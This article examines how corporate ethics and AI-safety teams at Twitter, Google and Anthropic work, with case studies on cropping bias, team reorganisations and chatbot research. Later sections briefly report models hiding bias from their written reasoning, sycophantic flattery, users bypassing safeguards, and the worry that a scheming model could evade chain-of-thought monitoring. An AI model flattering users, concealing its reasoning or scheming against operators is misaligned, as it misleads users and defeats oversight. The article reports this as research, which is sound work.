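Ethics staff got fixes adopted most easily when the law required them, when they improved the product, or when a scandal had already begun. In 2019 some practitioners asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica found out about a problem. A researcher in Ali and colleagues' study almost never used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams, and told them she was there to help them make a better product. During elections or public unrest, ethics staff could sometimes change models they would normally only advise on. The effects occasionally lasted.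 During such periods, one engineer developed a way to distinguish kinds of sensitive content, and it grew into a broader project.

These methods leave out problems that threaten neither the company nor many of its users. One product manager told Ahlawat and colleagues that if a fairness fix carried no legal risk and seriously hurt the product's results, there was "virtually no way to get that work on the road". An engineer wanted to promote local civic content on a social network, but the product team resisted because such a small part of the platform would not affect its main goals. A company that ranks problems by the number of users affected will tend to neglect small minorities, even when the harm to them is severe.

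At some companies, ethics staff had more formal support. Product teams had to submit documents at several stages before a launch, and reviewers could require essential changes immediately and leave slower ones for a later version. A few of Ali and colleagues' interviewees described compulsory impact assessments, after which a committee had to approve sensitive products. Staff at these companies had real influence, although it depended on their leaders' support. Formal reviews did not guarantee influence, since the scientist who heard that findings would not matter also worked at a company that had them.

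### What has changed since 2023

Interviews from 2019 to 2023 may no longer describe how companies work. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. Five of its nine authors work at Microsoft Research and so have some interest in a favourable answer, but the findings are mixed.

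Research has found that responsible-AI work has become more regular. In the early studies, developers often discovered bias by accident or looked for it only after a public complaint. From 2023, more of them described established tests, specialised jobs and formal company policies. Some employees' performance targets now include documenting their models, which partly addresses the old complaint that managers did not reward this work. The researcher Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they felt that people had come to take AI ethics more seriously.

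Yet more than 120 of the 161 papers reported that companies often gave this work a lower priority than other AI development. Most of these papers were recent. Only 54 of the 161 appeared before 2023, so at least 67 of the 107 later papers must have reported the problem. Some of the later papers may rely on older interviews, but practitioners in studies from 2024 and 2025 still said that tight deadlines forced them to test for bias only superficially. Start-ups gave the work even less support than large companies did.

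The newer research therefore revises the older account of ethics work as improvised, but mostly confirms that ethics staff are short of time, colleagues and support from their leaders. It provides less evidence on whether products have improved, since 106 of the papers relied on interviews and only two reported controlled experiments. A practitioner can accurately describe a new testing procedure in an interview without knowing whether it has prevented any harm.

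### Twitter's image-cropping algorithm

Twitter's decision to stop cropping most photos automatically is one of the best-documented product changes to involve an ethics team. On 18 September 2020, Colin Madland, a PhD student, complained on Twitter that its preview images favoured his white face over a Black colleague's. Other users spent the weekend testing the cropping algorithm with their own photos.

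Since 2018 Twitter had cropped photos with a saliency model, a program trained on records of people's eye movements to predict which part of a picture people will look at first. The model scored each point on a grid, and the software cropped the picture around the highest-scoring point. If two people stood far apart, the preview could leave one out. Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021) pointed out in *Image Cropping on Twitter* that this method exaggerates small differences. Two faces may score almost equally, but the software always picks the higher score, so everyone who sees the preview sees the same person.

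Twitter had already tested its image-cropping model for bias. Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) describes the test, which joined pairs of faces into one image and recorded which face contained the point the model scored highest. Twitter ran 200 trials for each pair of groups, such as white and Black people, and found no racial or gender bias.

Yee and colleagues ran a much larger version with 4,073 photos of celebrities. For each pair of groups, they drew one photo at random from each group, joined the two side by side and ran the model, repeating this 10,000 times. Their standard was demographic parity, under which the model should choose each group about equally often. They divided the first group's chance of being chosen by the second group's, and defined a ratio of 1 − ε or less as a disparate impact on the first group, where ε is a tolerance that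 the tester has to choose.

The table gives the results, most of which also appeared in Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021).

| Pair of groups | Group the model favoured | How often it chose that group | Distance from an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Women | 58% | 8 points |
| White and Black people | White people | 54% | 4 points |
| White and Black women | White women | 57% | 7 points |
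| White and Black men | White men | 52% | 2 points |
| White women and Black men | White women | 63.5% | 13.5 points |

For Black men paired with white women, the ratio was 36.5 to 63.5. The margin of error from random sampling was about one percentage point. In Twitter's original test, which had 200 trials, the margin would have been about seven points, so the company could easily have missed a four-point preference for white people.

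The result for race was less stable than the result for sex. When Yee and colleagues ran the model on each photo separately and then compared the scores, it favoured Black men over white men and its preference for white women over Black women shrank, but it still favoured women over men. One possible reason for the racial difference is that most of the photos had dark backgrounds, against which light skin stands out, although the researchers called this speculative. They also examined a complaint that the software focused on women's bodies. In a sample of 100 photos of each sex, it centred on something other than the head in no more than three, usually a sports shirt's number or a badge.

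Yee and colleagues concluded that treating each group equally would not be enough, because users would still have no say in how the preview presented them. They recommended removing this kind of cropping. In May 2021 Twitter announced that "how to crop an image is a decision best made by people". By then, its phone apps showed photos of standard proportions in full, and users could see a true preview before posting. The website still did not have this change in September, according to Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes* (2021).

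### The public contest

Twitter then invited outsiders to compete to find other faults in the same algorithm. It modelled the contest on "bug bounties", in which companies pay people who report security flaws, and said it wanted to set a precedent for the industry. The contest ran from 30 July to 6 August 2021, and Tech Brew (2021) put the total prize money at $7,000.

Bogdan Kulynych, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, won first prize by showing that the algorithm preferred young, slim and light-skinned faces. The second and third prizes went to entrants who found bias against people with white or grey hair and for English over Arabic script, according to Platformer's *How Twitter got research right*. Another entrant found that the algorithm rarely chose people in wheelchairs. Twitter's own study had already found a preference for white people, but it compared only two sexes and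 two racial groups, so it could not have revealed the other problems.

The rules gave extra points for harms that affected more people. Sasha Costanza-Chock, of the campaign group Algorithmic Justice League, objected that this discouraged work on small groups, such as trans people, who may suffer the worst harm. Ethics staff face a similar problem when they have to justify a project by the number of users it would help.

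### What made the change possible

Twitter promised on 1 October 2020 to rely less on automatic cropping, less than two weeks after Madland's complaint and more than seven months before it published the study. The study therefore cannot have started the change. It probably strengthened the case for the change by showing that the complaints were partly right and that a more balanced algorithm would not solve the whole problem. It also corrected Twitter's earlier finding of no bias.

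The change also cost little by the standards of a large platform, because Twitter did not have to give up an important source of revenue. Users who tried the uncropped photos liked them. One of the three researchers, Shubhanshu Mishra, worked on improving Twitter's models, so the ethics team was not criticising the system entirely from outside.

The contest needed support from senior executives. Chowdhury persuaded Parag Agrawal, the chief technology officer, and then met the chief executive, Jack Dorsey, who endorsed the idea. When other departments objected, Jutta Williams, the team's product lead, reminded them that Agrawal supported it. Twitter had already published the code, which made it easier to answer worries about trade secrets. The executives also accepted bad publicity. In one headline after the contest, NBC News called the algorithm racist, ageist, ableist and Islamophobic.

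Much of Twitter's case fits what Ahlawat and colleagues heard from ethics staff elsewhere. A public row had already begun, the fix improved the product, and senior people supported the team. The case shows that an ethics team could make good use of such conditions, but not that it could have stopped a profitable product that nobody outside the company had complained about. Chowdhury hoped to make the contest a permanent programme, but the company dismissed nearly all the team in November 2022, soon after Elon Musk took over.

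### Rules that can hold back a release

Safety staff rarely have authority over releases either, but the leading AI companies have published rules that give their findings more force, such as the danger threshold that OpenAI applied to its Astra model in August 2026. Under that rule, the company acted because it could not rule the danger out, so its safety staff did not have to prove that Astra was dangerous or that a pause would pay for itself. James's team, by comparison, had to show that a harmful feature would cost the company more money than a remedy. Published rules also let employees point to a public promise, which is awkward for an executive to ignore.

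A published threshold is still weaker than a veto, because the company that wrote it can also change it. At a workshop that Rakova and colleagues held for people interested in responsible AI, several groups proposed giving people at many levels, from individual employees to board members, the power to stop an AI system without being overruled. The safety committee of OpenAI's board can halt a release, which is closer to such a veto than any power ethics staff are known to have.

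Some rules for social harms exist, such as Microsoft's bans on certain uses of its AI. Deng and colleagues cite recent studies in which leading companies set risk thresholds that AI tools had to meet before deployment. Most of these rules are internal, so outsiders can't easily tell how strict they are or whether a product has ever failed them. Few of AI developers' published safety frameworks contain a trigger for discriminatory harm. The law is therefore the closest thing most ethics staff have to a binding threshold.

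The difference arises partly because people disagree about how much unfairness to allow. When an ethics specialist in Ali and colleagues' study recommended tools for measuring fairness, engineers asked whether they should aim for 80% or 85%, and often neither the law nor research gave a clear answer. If Twitter had banned any cropping tool that strayed more than five points from an even chance, its algorithm would have passed the overall comparison of white and Black people, at four points, but failed the comparison of white and Black women, at seven. Even a tool that passed every comparison would have left users without control over their own pictures.

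Thresholds for severe risks also require judgement, but companies have adopted them without waiting for everyone to agree. A company could decide before testing which groups to compare and how large a difference it would tolerate, publish both decisions, and require a named executive to justify any exception. This would work best for products with a clear measure of error, such as face analysis or speech recognition. Microsoft made such a comparison before it released its Phi-4 speech model, but it is not known to have promised to withhold the model if the differences were large.

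## Whether the two kinds of team still do different work

The argument about which agenda companies prefer makes sense only if they still have two separate agendas, and at Google that has become doubtful. One team of about 90 people tests whether the company's models help with biological and nuclear weapons, which is safety work, and also studies how chatbots affect users' state of mind, which is closer to ethics. If mixed teams like this replace separate ones, outsiders will learn little about a company's preferences from which teams it closes.

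### Google's review team

Google created its Responsible Innovation team in 2018, after the Project Maven protests, to review projects against the company's AI principles. The team was separate from the Ethical AI group that Gebru and Mitchell led. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) describes a central staff that included bias testers, and 423 volunteers who could spend a fifth of their working week helping.

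One review covered Imagen and Parti, two models that generate images from text. Google at first stopped even its own testers from generating people. The testers complained, so researchers made 20,000 artificial faces and showed that an existing program could pick out the photorealistic ones. Google then allowed images of people as long as no face looked real. A small internal assessment found that Imagen tended to show people with lighter skin and in jobs that matched Western gender stereotypes. Google cited this as one reason not to release Imagen publicly. A review of social harm could therefore hold back a model, at least while image generation was a research project. Google has since released several image generators.

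The number of reviews more than doubled in 2023, to over 500, according to Google's *AI Principles 2023 Progress Update* (2023). Most of the reviews concerned plans to put generative AI into products. In January 2024, Wired reported that Google was breaking up its Responsible Innovation team. The team had lost its founder, Jen Gennai, and 90% of its members were moving to the trust and safety team, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*. Both teams belonged to global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy, so most of the reviewers stayed in the same division under new managers.

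Google said their work would continue but gave few details. It is also unclear how much authority they lost. Google wrote that it reviewed every generative AI project, but Digital Watch reported that most teams did not have to consult the reviewers. The review requirement may have been stricter for generative AI than for other products.

### Into DeepMind and out again

Three months later, Pichai announced in *Building for our AI future* that the responsible-AI teams in Google's research division would join Google DeepMind, which the company had formed in 2023 by merging DeepMind with Google Brain. He wanted them "closer to where the models are built and scaled". The move put ethics and alignment researchers in the same laboratory, as they had been at Google Brain.

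In the same memo, Pichai told employees that Google was a business and not a place to "use the company as a personal platform" or to debate politics. Google had fired 28 employees that week over protests against its cloud contract with the Israeli government. Responsible-AI researchers were getting better access to the models just as Pichai warned all staff to be careful about how they disagreed with the company.

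Google reversed part of the move in 2026. On 5 August, Sundar Pichai and Demis Hassabis announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would hand the daily running of DeepMind to Koray Kavukcuoglu and become its chair. Later that month, Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal reported that the AI responsibility team would move from DeepMind to global affairs, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team into the unit that runs* (2026). DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dates the transfer to early September.

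The team's staff feared that they would lose independence and see less of what the developers of Gemini, Google's main family of models, were working on. Without this, they might not know which questions to study. Some asked to move to research teams that were staying in DeepMind, but managers refused, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. Google replied that many of its teams worked on safety and responsibility, and that bringing the responsibility teams "closer together" would help them better inform the safety of its models and products.

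Helen King, the DeepMind vice-president who leads the team, made more specific promises. She said its work would not change and it would keep its access to DeepMind, its computing resources and its headcount (Darth Sahara, 2026, *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*). She also said publishing research outside the company would remain important.

If King's promises hold, the team will keep most of what it needs for its daily work, but its new position will still involve a conflict of interest. A division that lobbies governments may not welcome a finding that Gemini is dangerous, especially while lawmakers are considering new rules. But global affairs has no model to finish, so its managers may feel less pressure to approve a launch than managers at DeepMind do.

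Google's reasons for the two moves are hard to reconcile. It thought in 2024 that responsible-AI staff would do better near the people who build the models, but in 2026 that they would do better near one another. Distance from the model builders could matter most just before a release. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), a Launch Review forum at DeepMind approves new models, so the team's influence will depend partly on whether its members still speak to that forum directly.

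### Where the alignment researchers are

DeepMind's alignment researchers appear to have stayed. According to *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026), their main group is the AGI Safety and Alignment Team, which works on technical approaches to existential risk. The reports about the transfer name only the AI responsibility team, and the staff's refused requests to join research teams show that DeepMind kept at least some of those teams.

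Google seems to have separated the people who change how a model behaves from many of those who assess what it might do to the public. Alignment researchers stayed close to the models, while ethics researchers joined the lobbyists. The people who test for weapons risks moved too, and their work is central to AI safety, so the split doesn't seem to be favouritism towards safety over ethics. The separation isn't complete, since Shallow Review's *Google Deepmind* also lists a group for assessing severe risks among DeepMind's own safety teams.

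The alignment researchers may have stayed because they need to work on training itself. Shah and Farquhar write that their team now focuses more on "landing things in production". An outside tester can learn a good deal from a finished model, but the testers at Google said they needed to know what the developers were planning, so their objection still partly stands.

Google had already combined safety with policy work. Tom Lue, a vice-president at DeepMind, oversees its legal, public policy, and frontier safety and governance teams, according to Stanford's *Tom Lue*. The September transfer extended this kind of arrangement to a larger group outside DeepMind.

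### Anthropic's Societal Impacts team

Anthropic divides the work in a similar way. Its Societal Impacts team is part of Jack Clark's institute, as are the people who test for weapons risks, while the Alignment group is separate. Anthropic describes Societal Impacts as a technical research team that explores how people use AI in the real world and works closely with policy and safeguards staff. The Alignment group works on ways to train, test and monitor very capable models.

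The two groups study the same model at different stages. Alignment researchers try to give Claude, Anthropic's model, certain values during training. In 2025 the Societal Impacts team checked which values Claude expressed to users. It took 700,000 anonymised conversations, kept about 308,000 that involved some judgement or opinion, and used another model to label the values in Claude's answers. Most matched what Anthropic had intended. A few rare groups of values, such as "dominance" and "amorality", did not, and the researchers thought users had probably bypassed the model's safeguards.

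An ethics researcher could use that study to ask whose values millions of people are hearing, and an alignment researcher could use it to find out whether training had worked. Anthropic evidently gets both kinds of information from one team, but the people who choose that team's questions are employees of the company whose values they are measuring.

### Bias in a model's behaviour

Responsible-AI researchers usually begin with the people a model might treat badly. Spanish speakers often leave out "he" or "she", for example, so a program that translates one sentence at a time has to guess the person's gender. Google's researchers collected Wikipedia biographies of people of known gender from 90 countries and counted how often a translation got the gender wrong. They tried to represent men and women equally, but found fewer biographies of non-binary people. Google reported that a newer model,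 which took account of the surrounding sentences, made 67% fewer gender errors.

In 2023, Anthropic's Societal Impacts team tested Claude 2 for discrimination. It wrote descriptions of 70 kinds of decision, such as whether to approve a loan, changed only the age, gender and race of the person concerned, and compared how likely the model was to answer "yes". Without special instructions, Claude 2 favoured women and people who were not white in some situations, and treated people over 60 less favourably than younger ones. Telling the model that discrimination was illegal reduced the differences considerably.

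Alignment researchers are more interested in whether a model hides the reasons for its decisions, or behaves well only when the test is simple. In 2025 Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks, who works on alignment at Anthropic, asked several models to screen job applicants. Instructions to avoid bias worked in a bare test, but often failed once the researchers added realistic details about the employer. The models then favoured Black over white candidates and women over men, by up to 12 percentage points, and their written reasoning showed no sign of the bias. Karvonen and Marks found patterns inside the models that represented race and gender, and suppressing those patterns reduced the differences to below 2.5 points.

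Both methods measure unequal treatment, and an ethics team could use either, but the two kinds of researcher want to learn different things. For an alignment researcher, finding hidden discrimination is good practice for detecting other hidden motives, including dangerous ones. An ethics researcher would also ask whether an employer should let a language model reject applicants at all, and suppressing a pattern inside the model does not answer that.

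Google's trouble with Gemini's image generation in February 2024 shows why a company needs both approaches. Google had tuned the model to show a range of people, and it produced racially diverse soldiers in Nazi-era uniforms. Google then paused the generation of images of people while it worked on a fix. An alignment researcher would say that the model applied an instruction where it made no sense. An ethics researcher would add that the instruction was a patch for unrepresentative training data, and ask who chose it and which users they consulted.

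### Emotional dependence on chatbots

Dependence is harder to measure because it develops over weeks and partly outside the conversation. Responsible-AI staff tend to study the user. When Google tested its chatbot Bard, it looked for situations in which people might mistake Bard for a human. Google then limited how far Bard could use personal pronouns for itself or imply that it was human. The AI responsibility team's research on the psychological effects of chatbots is the same kind of work.

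In 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab followed nearly 1,000 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. People who spent more time with it each day tended to report more loneliness and more emotional dependence. Participants chose how long to talk, so lonely people may have talked more. Anthropic's Societal Impacts team examined conversations with Claude and found that 2.9% were mainly for emotional support, advice or company, and that companionship and role-play made up less than 0.5%. Conversation records can't show whether someone has stopped seeing friends, so a low percentage doesn't establish that few users are dependent.

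Alignment researchers look to training for a cause of sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and tell them what they want to hear. Human raters often prefer answers that agree with them, so a model that learns from their ratings may become sycophantic. A researcher can test for this by stating a false belief, hinting that the user is attached to it, and recording how often the model agrees. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it was too flattering, and partly blamed the weight it had given to users' thumbs-up ratings. Google reported that Gemini 3 was less sycophantic than earlier models.

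Under this definition, the fault is a gap between what training rewards and what is good for the user, and the remedy is to change the reward. A psychologist might not be satisfied with this, because a chatbot could contradict its users whenever they were wrong and still become an isolated person's only company.

Google has also added manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's rules for severe risks. One of the framework's danger thresholds covers models that can "systematically and substantially manipulate users" and that someone could misuse to cause severe harm. Ethics researchers have long studied manipulation, but ethics findings usually lack a formal threshold like this one. The threshold covers only extreme cases, so a chatbot that made millions of people slightly lonelier might never reach it, although the total harm could be large.

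Google lists users' mental wellbeing and relationships with AI as research priorities alongside chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Four years earlier, it named technical failures and "historical unfair bias" as leading concerns. Both lists combine ethics with safety, but the newer report concentrates on "agentic and frontier risks". This suggests that Google now sets its priorities around the most capable models, even for subjects that ethics researchers would recognise.

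### An alignment researcher's campaign against military contracts

Individual researchers also take up concerns from both fields. Alex Turner was a research scientist at DeepMind, and Shallow Review lists him among DeepMind's safety staff. He had trained at a Berkeley centre that studies how to keep AI under human control. He resigned in 2026 over Google's work for the US government, a dispute about surveillance and weapons that would normally count as an ethics issue.

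Turner says he began his campaign after Department of Homeland Security officers killed at least two people in January 2026. He learned that Google sold cloud services to the department's agencies, and asked the heads of Google, DeepMind and Google Cloud to end the sales. None replied. By late February the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to allow "all lawful use" of their models, and Anthropic was refusing to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Turner helped collect about 250 colleagues' signatures on a petition asking Jeff Dean, by then Google's chief scientist, to oppose any deal without similar limits.

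Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for Google's military contracts. It required human control over each use of force and ruled out using AI to profile people who were not already under investigation. A seven-member body of senior staff would advise on contracts. Managers could overrule it, but once a year the company would have to tell employees who work on AI about any cases in which they had. Hassabis asked Turner to have policy staff evaluate the proposal, but Turner says he never received an assessment.

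In late April 2026 the press reported that Google had signed a classified agreement covering the use of its AI for any lawful government purpose. The contract stated that the parties did not intend the AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gave Google no right to veto the government's decisions. Turner left after the agreement was signed.

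Hassabis defended Google's military work in an interview, arguing that the world had become more dangerous, that democratic values could not be taken for granted, and that companies needed to work with governments. He said Google's principles still required benefits to substantially outweigh the risk of harm. The principles Google printed in 2022 also ruled out weapons and some kinds of surveillance in advance, but Google removed those bans in February 2025. Weighing benefits against harm is difficult when the customer's uses are classified.

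Outsiders cannot check Turner's private conversations. He infers from the contract's weak terms that Dean never threatened to resign, but the Pentagon might have refused better terms whatever Dean did. Dean did leave in August, but to start a company with Google as a founding investor, which does not look like a protest. There is also evidence that ethics review still had some influence at Google. Bloomberg reported that the company withdrew in February 2026 from a $100 million Pentagon drone-swarm contest after an internal ethics review, although it officially cited a lack of resources.

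Turner also objected to the classified deal on safety grounds. Researchers can often detect deception by reading a model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before an answer. He expected Google to install Gemini on isolated military computers, where Google's staff could not read that reasoning and the military might have nobody trained to do so. A model scheming against its operators would then be harder to catch, and it could do great damage there. The same contract could therefore give a government too much power over people and also leave too little human control over the model.

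### What remains distinct

Alignment work cannot resolve Turner's main complaint. A model that perfectly pursued its developer's aims would carry out a harmful contract effectively. Someone else has to ask whether the aims are acceptable and whether the company should have the power to choose them. Many alignment researchers care about these questions, as the 2026 petition and the employees' letter about slowing AI down both suggest, but their teams measure other things.

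Labour is another subject a mixed team can easily miss. In 2021 OpenAI hired a contractor whose workers in Kenya labelled descriptions of sexual abuse and violence to help train a filter for toxic text. Time reported that the workers took home less than $2 an hour and that some described lasting distress. The labels were useful data for a team that wants a safer chatbot, but an ethics researcher would count the pay and the distress as part of the product's harm even if the filter worked perfectly. Anthropic's economists study AI's effect on jobs across the economy, which is a different question from how an AI company treats the people who prepare its data.

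A company's business model raises a similar difficulty. Staff can make a chatbot less flattering, but its owner may still have a reason to keep people using it for as long as possible. Discouraging heavy use could reduce revenue, and neither sycophancy tests nor danger thresholds require anyone to propose it.

Corporate responsible-AI teams have seldom had much freedom to pursue these subjects either. Gebru's paper discussed the energy that large models consume and who is harmed as a result, and Google ordered her to withdraw it. A team in the division that lobbies for Google is unlikely to publish research on whether Google has too much influence over governments. Much of that criticism now comes from outside organisations such as Gebru's institute, which have no access to unreleased models and can't delay a launch.
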